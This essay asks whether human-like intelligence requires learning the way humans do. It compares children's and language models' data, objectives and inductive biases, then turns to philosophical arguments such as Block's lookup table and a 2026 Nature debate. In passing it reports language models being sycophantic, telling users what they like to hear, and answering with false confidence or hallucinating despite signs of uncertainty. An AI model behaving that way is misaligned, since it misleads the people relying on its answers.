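# Is human intelligence inseparable from the way humans learn, and how should machine intelligence be judged?

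## The argument, and how human and machine learners differ

Every learner, whether a child or a computer program, meets only a limited number of cases. Its generalisation is what it predicts or does in new ones. People generalise from years of sights, sounds and conversation. Language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, generalise mainly from text. Developers first train them to predict text, then usually train them further on feedback and on tasks with checkable answers. The best of these systems now converse, write software and solve hard mathematics problems, and their behaviour often resembles that of a capable person.

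Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about what the resemblance between human and machine behaviour shows, and the disagreement reached the journal *Nature* in 2026. Some judge a machine by what it can do. Others hold that human intelligence is inseparable from the way humans learn, so a machine that learns the same behaviour in another way has something different, however well it performs. Assessing that view requires saying exactly what a "way of learning" is.

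### What a statistical learning model is

A statistical learning model determines how a learner goes from data to predictions. It includes the rules that the learner can represent. A program that can represent only straight lines will fit a straight line to any set of points, even points that lie on a circle. Among the rules it can represent, a learner has an inductive bias, which is a preference for some generalisations over others that fit the same data equally well. A prior expresses an inductive bias by giving each hypothesis a probability before any data come in. The model also includes an objective, which is the quantity that learning increases or decreases, and a method for updating the learner on new data. The data are not part of the model, but they matter as much as the rest, since the same learner will learn different things from different experience.

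In a language model the rules are settings of a very large set of adjustable numbers, the weights θ. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and in the first stage of training the objective is to make this loss small:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

The loss falls when the network gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. At each step of gradient descent, a program finds the small change to the weights that would reduce the loss fastest and makes it, replacing the weights θ with θ − α∇L(θ), where α sets the size of the step. The network's inductive bias comes from its design, its starting weights and this updating procedure, and nobody writes it down in advance. Thomas Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, uses the wider definition common in machine learning, in which inductive bias is anything,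 other than the data, that influences the learner's conclusion.

Data alone do not determine a rule. If each number in the sequence 2, 4, 8 doubles the one before, the next is 16. If the nth number is n² − n + 2, the first three numbers are the same, but the next is 14. Adding c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) to this second rule leaves the first three numbers unchanged, because one of the brackets is zero for each of them, but makes the fourth 14 + 6c, which can be any number. More data rule out some rules but still leave others. If the fourth number is 16, both doubling and the rule with c = 1/3 fit, but doubling gives 32 as the fifth number and the other rule gives 30.

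By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a rule after seeing the data is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the data under that rule. The sequence 2, 4, 8 has a probability of 1 under both doubling and n² − n + 2, so it doesn't change the odds between them, and the choice depends on the priors. A learner that starts at nine to one in favour of doubling ends at nine to one. Two learners with different priors can therefore agree on every case so far and disagree on the next.

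People seem to share many of these preferences. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) tracked people as they solved puzzles that require inferring an abstract rule from a few examples. Performance varied widely, but people who got a puzzle wrong often reached the same wrong solution through the same sequence of edits. The paper suggests that shared inductive biases may explain this. It also attributes people's ability to learn quickly from little information to such biases, because they narrow the set of rules a person has to consider.

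### The argument and the claims inside it

With these terms the argument is short:

1. Human intelligence consists in a particular way of generalising from experience, which the human statistical learning model determines.
2. A language model generalises by a different statistical learning model.
3. So a language model's human-like behaviour is not human-like intelligence.

Human-like intelligence here means learning, generalising and making mistakes as humans do. The conclusion follows only if the two models differ in the respects that make human intelligence what it is. No two people have exactly the same biases, yet nobody infers that one of them lacks human-like intelligence. A defender of the argument therefore has to say how much detail a description of human learning should include. A full description would fit only one person, while a loose one, such as "learning from errors of prediction",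 may also fit a language model.

The counterpoint is compatible with the argument's conclusion but limits what follows from it. A machine that learns differently from humans may still have intelligence in the broad sense, the ability to learn and to solve varied problems. It may reach human-level performance, doing a task as well as people do by whatever process, and an employer will pay for that. It may also be dangerous, because a program that finds and exploits flaws in software does the same damage however it acquired the skill. The argument and the counterpoint conflict only when someone concludes that a machine that is not human-like is therefore not intelligent or not a cause for worry.

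People who make this argument tend to conflate claims that need different kinds of support. The definitional claim is that having the human statistical learning model is part of what human-like intelligence is. Because this claim is about what the term means, no test score can refute it, and it doesn't predict what machines will be able to do. A criterion for intelligence could also require the right kind of process without requiring the human one. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) judges people and machines alike by process, including whether they produce many attempts and revise the ones that fail, and it distinguishes having such a feature from only displaying it. It argues that AI agents debating one another's answers only display genuine argument, because they change their answers mainly through agreement and the debate tends to become a majority vote. A machine could in principle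 meet such a criterion without learning as a child does.

The practical claim is that no learner with a different model will match human behaviour across the full range of situations. This is a demanding prediction. A single failure does not establish it, since the next system may not repeat the failure, and success on a limited set of tests does not refute it. Van Rooij and colleagues went further in 2024 and offered a proof that rebuilding human-like, human-level cognition by computation is intractable even under idealised conditions. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) summarises that proof and cautions that merely pointing to the difference between human and machine cognition may lead people to underestimate what machines can do. Whether a different prior must lead to different behaviour is partly a mathematical question.

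The evidential claim is more modest. It holds that the same behaviour is weaker evidence of intelligence when the process behind it differs from ours. In Bayesian terms, a behaviour B supports the hypothesis of intelligence to the extent that the ratio

P(B | intelligent) / P(B | not intelligent)

exceeds 1. When a person explains why a joke is funny, almost nothing except getting the joke would produce the explanation, so the ratio is high. A language model may have trained on thousands of explanations of similar jokes, so the same words could come from a system that grasps none of them, and the ratio drops. How far it drops depends on the test, because a problem unlike anything in the training text pushes it back up.

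Whether a system is intelligent is a separate question from whether it is conscious, that is, whether there is anything it is like to be that system.

### Data

The amount of language each learner receives is the easiest difference to measure. Frank (2026) estimates in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* that a young child receives between 100,000 and 1 million words a month. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) extend the estimate to older ages. For machines, the Chinese company DeepSeek gives the figures for its newest models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and *CypherTurn* (2026), a paper on a database benchmark, lists them for several other models whose weights are public.

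| Learner | Language received | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Child to age three | At most 30–40 million words | Frank |
| Child to age 13 | About 100 million words (range 50–200 million) | *Reading Without a Reader* |
| Person of college age | About 350 million words | *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* |
| GPT-3 | Over 400 billion tokens | Griffiths |
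| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion tokens | *CypherTurn* |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion tokens | *CypherTurn* |
| GLM-5 | 28.5 trillion tokens | *CypherTurn* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion tokens | *DeepSeek-V4* |

Assuming 1.3 tokens per word, 33 trillion tokens is about 25 trillion words, or as much language as some 250,000 children encounter by age 13. Griffiths calculated that reading GPT-3's training text aloud nonstop at 150 words a minute would take more than 5,000 years. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V4-Pro gives more than 400,000 years.

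These ratios need careful reading because children hear words while they see, touch and do things, and other people respond to them, whereas the network receives only text. *Reading Without a Reader* presents its comparison only as an order of magnitude, and the paper on verb phrases warns that comparing human words with machine tokens may mislead. Two learners can also receive the same number of words but very different kinds of language, as *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) points out. These differences don't close a gap of five orders of magnitude in text, but the gap in total experience is smaller, and there is no agreed way to measure it.

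Frank estimated how much children learn from each additional word they hear. He used vocabulary reports that parents had filled in for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child produces a given word are proportional to the child's age raised to a power κ. A κ of 1 would mean that every hour of listening counts the same, and a higher κ means that later hours count for more. The estimates ran from 10.6 to 13.3. At the lower value, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by about 1,500, whereas with a κ of 1 it would only double them. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may pick up "ibex" from a few mentions at the zoo.

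For comparison, Frank trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on up to 24 million words of speech to children. Their κ stayed around 1. Each addition of data removed a constant proportion of the remaining error, while the children's proportional returns rose. He suggests that the children's returns rose because their memory and processing speed mature and because they use the words they already know to work out new ones. Frank acknowledges that the result relies on parents' reports and on how well a model fits the records, and that no experiment changed the cause. The result also concerns ordinary pre-training of small networks. Frank allows that language models may acquire rapid word learning by other means, such as training on many small learning tasks, so the finding is better evidence of a difference between children and today's standard method than of a permanent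 difference between people and machines.

### Objectives and updating

Human and machine learners have different kinds of objectives. In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compares the pressures on animals with those on language models. Animals must keep their bodies' internal state within narrow bounds (homeostasis) and avoid harm. Natural selection has given them drives for status and reproduction, along with fear, anger and disgust, which help them survive. Social animals also devote a great deal of brainpower to working out what others think and whose side they are on. A language model's training signal comes mostly from the statistics of human text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs and adjusts the model's weights to make them more likely. Models also undergo commercial selection, because companies compare versions by how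 much people use them. Karpathy connects this commercial selection with sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they like to hear.

The recipe for DeepSeek-V4 gives more detail on the later stages of training. After pre-training, the company trains separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. Each specialist learns first from good examples, then by reinforcement learning with success criteria specific to its field. Finally, the company trains a single model to reproduce the specialists' behaviour, a step called distillation. "Text predictor" therefore only partly describes what a current system is trained to do, though nothing in the recipe corresponds to staying alive.

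Karpathy thinks a learner's objective matters more than its learning algorithm or whether it runs on neurons or computer chips, because the objective determines where the learner ends up in the long run. He uses this idea to explain why language models' abilities are so uneven. An animal faces many tasks at once, some set by rivals, and failing any of them can be fatal, so it is under pressure to be generally competent. A language model that miscounts the letters in a word faces no such consequence. The explanation is plausible, but he offers it as an interpretation, not a test result.

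People also keep learning throughout their lives, whereas a deployed language model's weights normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. The model can still adapt within a conversation, because everything in its input influences the next token, and DeepSeek-V4 accepts inputs of up to a million tokens. That adaptation is lost when the session ends unless someone saves the text or uses it for further training. *DeepSeek-V4* lists online learning, in which a system learns continuously as it operates, as a direction for future work. This difference between people and models may therefore disappear as engineering practice changes.

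### Human intelligence as a solution to human limits

Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton, asks why human learning has the features it has. He identifies the problems that human minds must solve and works out what a good solution would look like. He traces the character of those problems to limits on time, computation and communication.

Time comes first because it caps the data. People who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived to collect them, and even a whole life of learning comes to well under a million hours. An engineer who wants a better system can often buy more data. A person cannot, so the only way to learn more from the same experience is to have a better inductive bias. Griffiths suggests that evolution supplied much of it, as a kind of "pre-training", and he compares this with metalearning, in which an outer loop of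 optimisation prepares a system to learn quickly in an inner loop. One well-known method chooses starting weights θ that make the following sum small, where each Lₜ is the loss on one task t:

Σ Lₜ(θ − α∇Lₜ(θ))

The expression in brackets is the network after one step of learning on that task. The method looks for the starting point from which a single step helps most across all the tasks, which then works as a learned inductive bias. If evolution did something similar for people, comparing a child's 100 million words with a model's trillions leaves out what evolution contributed to human learning. The method also suggests that engineers could give a machine a more human bias, which researchers have begun to test by training models on about as much data as a child gets.

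Limited computation explains why people break problems into parts. A computer search has shown that 20 moves or fewer will solve a Rubik's cube from any position, but the shortest solutions have little structure and fill a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet. Griffiths formalises the trade-off as rational metareasoning: a mind should choose the computation c that gives the best value of

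maxₐ E[u(x) | a, c] − cost(c)

that is, the expected benefit of the action a that looks best after the computation, less the cost of thinking. This helps to reconcile two pictures of human beings, the error-prone decision-makers whom psychologists describe and the versatile problem-solvers whom computer scientists envy. Shortcuts produce the errors, and the need to economise produces the skill.

People cannot copy the contents of one brain into another, but they can build on one another's learning through language, teaching, writing and institutions such as scientific journals. A company can copy a trained network, or pool the experience of many machines in one. Griffiths concludes that systems without the human limits may lack the traits that go with them but would still be intelligent, with "a different flavor of intelligence". He still describes his research in these terms.

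This account makes the argument's first premise more specific by explaining which features make human generalisation distinctive and why. It also supports the counterpoint. If those features are solutions to constraints, then a system under other constraints can solve problems well without them, and Griffiths's reasoning gives no grounds for reserving the word "intelligence" for one set of solutions. However, the contrast between humans and machines is less clear than it looked in 2020, because machines have limits on computation too. DeepSeek redesigned its models because the computation required by the standard attention mechanism grows with the square of the input's length, and at a million tokens DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs only 27 per cent of its predecessor's computation per token. Language models also learn from text by people who had to work in small steps and explain themselves to others,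 so they can acquire some of the products of human limits without having those limits themselves.

### How deep the difference goes

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that the training objective gives a reason to expect inhuman thinking. A person can write whatever comes to mind, but a system predicting the sentence has to work out what that particular writer will put next, which can be much harder. Suppose a web page lists products of two large primes, each followed by its factors. The author only had to multiply the primes, but a perfect predictor would have to factorise each product. Yudkowsky also cites the results sections of scientific papers, where predicting the text means predicting the experiment's outcome, and prose that took its author days to write but that the network must predict token by token. He adds that an observer can predict somebody's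 mistakes without being prone to them. He concludes that the task is different from being a human and harder, and that it would be surprising if training on it produced human ways of thinking.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to the point in an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* describes an actress who learns to predict each drunk in a bar individually. She does not get drunk by doing this, and her predictions would be worse if she did. People often predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, which works because their brains share the same basic structure. A network that starts without that structure cannot use itself as a template in this way. The supplement therefore makes a version of the evidential claim, that sounding angry is much weaker evidence of anger in a model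 than in a person.

Critics on the forums that carried the 2023 post accepted that text prediction keeps rewarding improvement past the human level, but they rejected the post's comparison of its difficulty with that of the brain's task. Brains also reduce their errors in predicting what the senses will deliver next, and predicting that perfectly is as unlimited a task as predicting text perfectly. No actual learner gets near either limit. What a learner becomes depends on how it uses its limited resources, and the most efficient way to predict a person's systematic mistakes may be to run something like the process that produces them. Yudkowsky has since endorsed a weaker reading, that text prediction is harder than matching human ability because a predictor that matched it would still have room to improve. That reading is sound, but it concerns how capable a predictor could become and doesn't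 show much about whether its thinking would resemble ours.

Another reply concerns where a model's useful reasoning comes from. A model might forecast the end of a news story directly, or it might predict how a person would reason about the story step by step and use the result. To the extent that the step-by-step method works better, the model's ability comes partly from human reasoning steps it has learned to reproduce. How deeply human and machine learners differ is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may vary from task to task. Reinforcement learning complicates the question further, because current models no longer learn from prediction alone.

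Scott Alexander develops the comparison with the brain in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). In his account, human learning is nested inside evolution, which shaped the genome that builds the brain. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain then learns by predicting its next sensory input and correcting the errors. For AI, companies take the place of evolution, and token prediction takes the place of sensory prediction. The training process does not describe the resulting thought in either case. A person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction, although selection for reproduction built the brain that does it. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses a model as "just" a predictor, but it is weaker evidence that the two learners are alike. Alexander calls the analogy close but inexact and grants that some differences between the algorithms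 might be important.

In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026) makes a careful case that human and machine learning have much in common. Associationism is the view that minds learn by forming and adjusting associations in response to experience. Critics long held that this mechanism was too weak to produce language or structured thought. Rothschild points out that supervised learning, in which a system makes a guess, compares it with a target and adjusts itself slightly, is now used in systems for language, images and games. The hard part was finding usable targets. For text, the target is the next token. For image generation, engineers add noise to a picture and train a network to predict the noise. In chess, where the only outside signal is a win or a loss at the end, a program learns to predict how promising a position is by using its later estimates as targets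 for its earlier ones.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects that "Supervised learning is not something that happens in nature." Rothschild agrees that nature provides no labelled examples, but he thinks brains may construct their own targets. The next moment of experience can correct the last prediction, and in mammals dopamine signals track the difference between expected and actual reward, much as the chess method does. He calls this evidence suggestive. He argues that if today's AI systems are useful models of human learning, they support the idea of a gradual, error-driven mechanism that works across many domains. He concedes that the machines train on far more data, use algorithms with no known biological implementation and fail in ways that people do not. He also allows that people may have inborn biases about number, space and agency, and he stresses that what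 a network learns depends heavily on its design.

Rothschild's case concerns one part of the statistical learning model, the method of updating, which he describes abstractly. Two learners can both correct their errors in small steps and still differ in which rules they can represent, which they prefer, what they predict and what they learn from. His argument weakens the idea that human learning must rest on a mechanism that machines lack, but a defender of the first premise can still argue that what is distinctively human lies in the biases and the objectives.

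Robert Long, a philosopher who works on AI minds, attributes much of the difference between human and machine learners to what they predict. In *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay*, he grants for the sake of argument that all human cognition is prediction, but points out that people predict motor commands, sensations and the state of their own bodies, and that billions of years of evolution have shaped these targets. Language models usually have no bodies, can run as many copies at once, and learn language first, whereas people have experiences before they have words for them. Long does not think any of this shows that the models lack intelligence or consciousness. He draws a comparison with animal research, in which scientists both overrated and underrated animals' abilities by asking only whether the animals acted like humans.

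Long thinks researchers should study the pattern of a model's errors. Everyone makes mistakes, so the fact that a model makes them proves nothing, and neither does the reply that people make them too. Particular errors can be informative. For example, some language models that have learned a fact in the form "A is B" can't answer when asked about it from B to A, and Long takes this as a sign that they store knowledge by a mechanism quite different from ours. Anyone who also infers from such a failure that the model is not intelligent has to explain what the failure shows about the capacity in question.

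## Philosophical arguments about judging a mind by its behaviour

Philosophical behaviourists held that whether a system has a mind depends only on how it behaves and how it would behave in other circumstances. If they are right about intelligence, how a machine learned matters only through its effect on the machine's behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block tried to refute this view in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) by describing a machine that converses as well as a person but has no intelligence. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched a similar machine in 1956, but Block developed the full argument, and his version still influences the debate about language models.

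### Block's lookup table

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block thought human judges were too gullible for their verdicts to define intelligence. His example was a program by Joseph Weizenbaum, about two hundred lines long, that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. When somebody typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program ranked "father" above "everybody" and produced a stock question about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

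Block therefore gave the behaviourist a better definition before attacking it: intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. This definition counts paralysed people, and clever people who pretend to be stupid, as intelligent, because they have the capacity even when they don't use it. It also seems to exclude unintelligent things that pretend to be intelligent, since it is hard to see how something could pretend perfectly without being intelligent.

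His machine works as follows:

1. The programmers limit the conversation to an hour. A typist can produce only so much text in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite.
2. From all the possible conversations they select those in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the personality consistent, they might write down what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.
3. They record the selected conversations on tape.
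4. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
5. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

If the programmers have done their work properly, the machine has a sensible reply to anything, so it meets the improved definition. But it only matches strings of text, and Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". When it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. Block extends the idea to a robot. Senses with limited resolution can deliver only a finite number of different inputs in a finite time, so in principle programmers could write a table covering everything a person might see, hear and do.

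Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. This is much weaker than saying that the processing must be human. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, contribute to our journals and make films we enjoy. If psychologists then discovered that Martian minds worked by very different mechanisms, he thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide that Martians weren't intelligent. The lookup table shows only that one way of producing the behaviour does not count as intelligent, and leaves many others open. Block thinks the table lacks a certain richness of processing, perhaps the use of general principles for learning and solving problems, but he admits that he can't say exactly what it is.

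The example supports the evidential claim because it shows that identical behaviour can come from a system with no intelligence. It does little to support the definitional claim, though Block gives that claim more support in a footnote. Hilary Putnam had argued that a word such as "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of our standard samples, so something can look like gold without being gold. Block suggests that "intelligence" may similarly refer to whatever natural kind human information processing belongs to. Human processing would then set the standard, but the kind might be broad enough to include the Martians, in which case intelligence would not require every detail of how humans learn.

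The table also lacks the ability to generalise, which is central to the argument about human learning. The programmers dealt with every case in advance, so if someone erased one conversation from the tape, the machine would have no basis for reconstructing it.

### The replies about size

Take a conversation of 1,000 characters, or roughly 200 words, written with 30 symbols. The number of possible strings is

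30¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10^(1000 × log₁₀ 30) ≈ 10¹⁴⁷⁷

Most of the possible strings of characters are gibberish, but the table would still be too large to build without them. Even if a sensible writer had only two choices at each character, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, strings of 1,000 characters. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table that stored one conversation on each atom would run out of atoms at 266 characters, or about fifty words. Block's own estimate for an hour's conversation is 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, assuming a hundred sentences with 10¹⁵ possibilities each.

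The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block's machine is logically possible and that passing Turing's test therefore doesn't guarantee intelligence. He then asks what the test shows about a machine that has to fit into the physical world. In computer science, an interactive proof convinces a questioner of a claim through unpredictable questions that the other party probably couldn't keep answering if the claim were false. Suppose a machine has stored replies for only half of the conversations that a judge might begin. It will survive one randomly chosen conversation half the time, but twenty only about once in a million attempts. Repeated success is strong statistical evidence of a general capacity. If the machine also has far less storage than it would need to hold replies for every conversation, that capacity can't come from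 memorised replies. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's objection and allows that another objection to the test might succeed.

Hector Levesque, another computer scientist, made a similar argument in 2009 using a simpler task, adding up twenty ten-digit numbers. A book that listed the answer to every such problem would need about 10²⁰⁰ entries, so any book that could exist would have to contain a method of addition instead. A person who memorised that method would know how to add. Levesque was mainly responding to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written rules, but the reasoning also applies to Block's table.

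Block had already argued that size is irrelevant because the behaviourist is analysing the concept of intelligence, and a logically possible counterexample refutes such an analysis whether or not anyone could build it. The limits on storage come from physics, which could have been different while human psychology stayed the same. If matter were infinitely divisible, for example, the whole tape might fit inside a head. Block also argues that a behaviourist who requires the machine to be compact has set a condition on what happens inside it, which concedes psychologism.

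Block also doubted that a compact program would necessarily be intelligent. A computer that calculated the behaviour of every neuron in your brain would not need an exponentially growing lookup table, but he thought one could argue that it would only simulate your thinking without doing any thinking itself. This was the least secure part of his case, and Shieber reports that Block told him in 2002 that it went too far.

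Block and Shieber are both right, because they answer different questions. If the table is even possible, intelligence can't be defined as the capacity to reply sensibly. Sensible replies are still just as good as evidence of intelligence, because nobody who talks to an actual machine needs to worry that it contains 10¹⁴⁷⁷ recorded conversations. The philosopher James Moor interpreted Turing's test as a source of such evidence. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* explains that he treated passing a rigorous test as good evidence of intelligence, though later results could still overturn that conclusion.

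Language models are compact by this standard. They memorise some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the models can memorise only a limited amount and that they produce text that is not in their training data. A compact system needs some rule to handle the enormous number of cases it has not stored, so it needs an inductive bias, but the calculation does not show that this bias must be a human one. A more careful sceptic says that the rules work only for cases close to the training examples, a claim that experiments have to settle.

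### Levels of description

Philosophers call a mental state multiply realisable if it can occur in different physical materials, as money can take the form of coins, paper or entries in a bank's computer. Functionalism, the view most often associated with this idea, defines a mental state by what causes it and what it causes. On this view, pain is roughly the state that injury causes and that leads to distress, a wish for it to stop and attempts to escape, so a creature with such a state would feel pain whether it had neurons or silicon chips.

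Functionalists differ from behaviourists because they also count the relations between mental states. Block notes in *Troubles with Functionalism* that an organism could therefore have a mind by the behaviourist's standard but not by the functionalist's. This is possible because two systems can behave alike even when their internal states are related in different ways.

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of describing a system that processes information. The computational level describes what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level describes how it represents the problem and what steps it takes. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. A shop till and a clerk with a pencil can both add up a bill, so they do the same thing at the computational level. The till works in binary and the clerk carries tens from column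 to column, so they use different algorithms as well as different hardware.

A statistical learning model belongs to the upper two levels. The objective and the prior belong to the computational level, because they define what the learner has to get right and which answers it favours. The way the learner represents and updates rules belongs to the algorithmic level. These two levels overlap somewhat, since the answers a neural network favours depend on both its design and its updating procedure. But the model doesn't describe what the machine is made of.

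A functionalist can therefore accept a silicon mind and still hold the definitional claim. On this view, a system that reproduced the human learning process on chips would have human-like intelligence. A language model on the same chips would lack it if its objective, biases and updating differed from the human ones in the respects that matter, so the charge of prejudice against silicon does not apply to this position. But functionalism does not show that the position is correct, because the functionalist still has to decide how much detail a description of the human process must include.

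The practical claim also depends on the level at which we compare models. If two learners have "different models" whenever they would draw different conclusions from the same experience, it is almost trivial that a machine with a different model will not match us everywhere. The different conclusions will show up somewhere in its behaviour, unless different experience happens to compensate. But if "different models" only means different algorithms, the two learners might agree in every case, as the till and the clerk do. The practical claim is then a real prediction that no other algorithm will converge on human behaviour. The lookup table is not a counterexample to this prediction, because nobody will ever build one.

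Some people with severe amnesia form no lasting new memories of events, yet they converse and reason. This is a problem for the view that human-like intelligence consists in continuing to learn. A defender of this view can reply that these patients still generalise in a human way from what they learned before. That is reasonable, but it means that fixed weights alone don't disqualify a language model either. The defender could instead appeal to the patients' history, since they once learned as other people do. Block would not accept history as the deciding factor, because he says that a lookup table produced by cosmic accident would be exactly as unintelligent as one that programmers had spent years writing.

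### The exchange in *Nature*

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a commentary that reached a wide scientific audience in February 2026, answers in its subtitle that "the evidence is clear". Its four authors work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks a human can do. They don't think there is an exact threshold, but they think humans clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't, despite its superhuman arithmetic.

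Erika Johnson, in the University of California's account of the commentary, describes three tiers of evidence: ordinary literacy and conversation; achievements such as gold medals in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields; and revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve. Chen and his co-authors hold that current models already meet the first two. They add that nobody looks inside other people's heads to check that they understand. In the extracts in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they say that people infer understanding from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, and that machines should be judged the same way.

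This is an inference to the best explanation, which means comparing the hypotheses that could account for the observed facts and accepting the one that explains them best. Its strength depends on how plausible the rival hypotheses are. A large stock of remembered solutions to similar problems is a serious rival, and so is a collection of narrow skills, but Block's table is not. The inference is also stronger when the judge probes harder. William Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, takes up Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". An expert who deliberately looks for weaknesses excludes many more alternatives than an ordinary user who accepts a fluent answer.

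Much of the commentary tries to separate what intelligence requires from what humans happen to have. It argues that intelligence doesn't require a body, citing Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and an imaginary alien who talks to us by radio. It argues that intelligence doesn't require independent goals either, since the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it answered only when someone asked. Some object that children learn concepts from a few examples while language models need vast amounts of data. The commentary replies that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is as good a player as one who took a year.

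The chess example shows that speed of learning and strength of play are separate, but it works less well for general intelligence. The two masters are equal at chess, but if both took up Go, most people would expect the one who had learned chess in a year to do better. General intelligence includes the ability to learn, so learning efficiency is part of it. The example also compares two humans, who presumably generalise in much the same way, so it provides no evidence about a learner that generalises differently.

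One could still reply that the objection is based on measuring efficiency at the wrong stage. If evolution was a kind of pre-training, as Griffiths suggests, efficiency should be measured by how fast the finished system learns something new. This reply is better than the chess example, but it depends on evidence about what trained systems can learn, which the analogy doesn't provide.

Daniel Story, a reader at Daily Nous, observed that the commentary defines general intelligence by reference to human tasks and then calls it anthropocentric to include tasks that require a body. He added that a disembodied alien may be intelligent and still not meet this definition. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the commentary, objects to the question of whether machines have human-level intelligence. It argues that the term covers many related abilities, so the answer may be yes in one sense and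 no in another.

The commentary supports a conclusion about human-level performance and, less directly, about intelligence in the broad sense. It is not evidence that models have human-like intelligence, and its argument doesn't need it to be. Leon Bergen, one of its authors, says in Johnson's article that the models learned "through processes unlike human learning". He and a defender of the definitional claim could agree on every fact about a language model and disagree only about whether to call it intelligent without qualification.

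In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of a reply they published in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that Chen and his co-authors confuse statistical approximation with intelligence. They also say that Chen and his co-authors weakened the original idea of artificial general intelligence, which required flexible competence under new conditions. Developers train systems on material that closely resembles the tests, so a system that scores high may still fail on slightly different problems. The reply cites medical models that became unstable after minor changes but still answered correctly when key inputs were missing, so they must have been getting those answers from something else.

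Their most relevant evidence is a comparison of how people and models judge the reliability of news sources. People and models often reached the same classifications but used different criteria. When the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while models tended to answer confidently even when the input contained explicit signs of uncertainty. This is a real example of what Block had to imagine, processes that agree in output but weigh the evidence differently, and it supports the evidential claim. It also shows that such a difference can be detected by examining confidence and reasons.

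The slogan that statistical approximation is not general intelligence is weaker than this evidence. Any learner that generalises from limited data approximates something, and scientists describe human learning in statistical terms too, so calling the model's method statistical doesn't distinguish it from ours. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a stronger case when they list what current systems lack, including reliability under new conditions, persistent goals and long-horizon reasoning. But an observer can check for all of these in behaviour, and a later system might have them without learning in a more human way. If one did, the critics would have to accept that it was generally intelligent or say openly that their objection was never about behaviour. Their reply concerns the shortcomings of the systems of early 2026 and doesn't establish that a different learning process must always fall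 short.

### Seven fault lines

Two of these critics had already explained the difference in process at length. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, divide judgement into seven stages and describe what people and language models do at each.

| Fault line | What people use | What a language model uses |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Sensory and social information | Text prompts |
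| Parsing | Perception of a situation | Division of text into tokens |
| Experience | Memory, intuitions and learned concepts | Patterns in numerical representations of tokens |
| Motivation | Emotions, motives and goals | Statistical inference through the network's layers |
| Causal reasoning | Reasoning that combines information | Combination of the text in the context |
| Metacognition | Monitoring of confidence and errors | Forced confidence and hallucination |
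| Value | Judgement that takes values into account | Probabilistic prediction |

The paper calls the result "epistemia", in which plausible language replaces the evaluation of evidence, so that readers feel they know something without having judged it. The paper illustrates the first stage with a transcript of the threat "say that again and see what happens". Without tone of voice or gesture, a model may read the sentence as neutral. A person reading the transcript would lack those cues too, which weakens the example. A fair comparison would give both the same transcript. The paper does report that models have improved at detecting sarcasm and emotion but typically remain below human levels.

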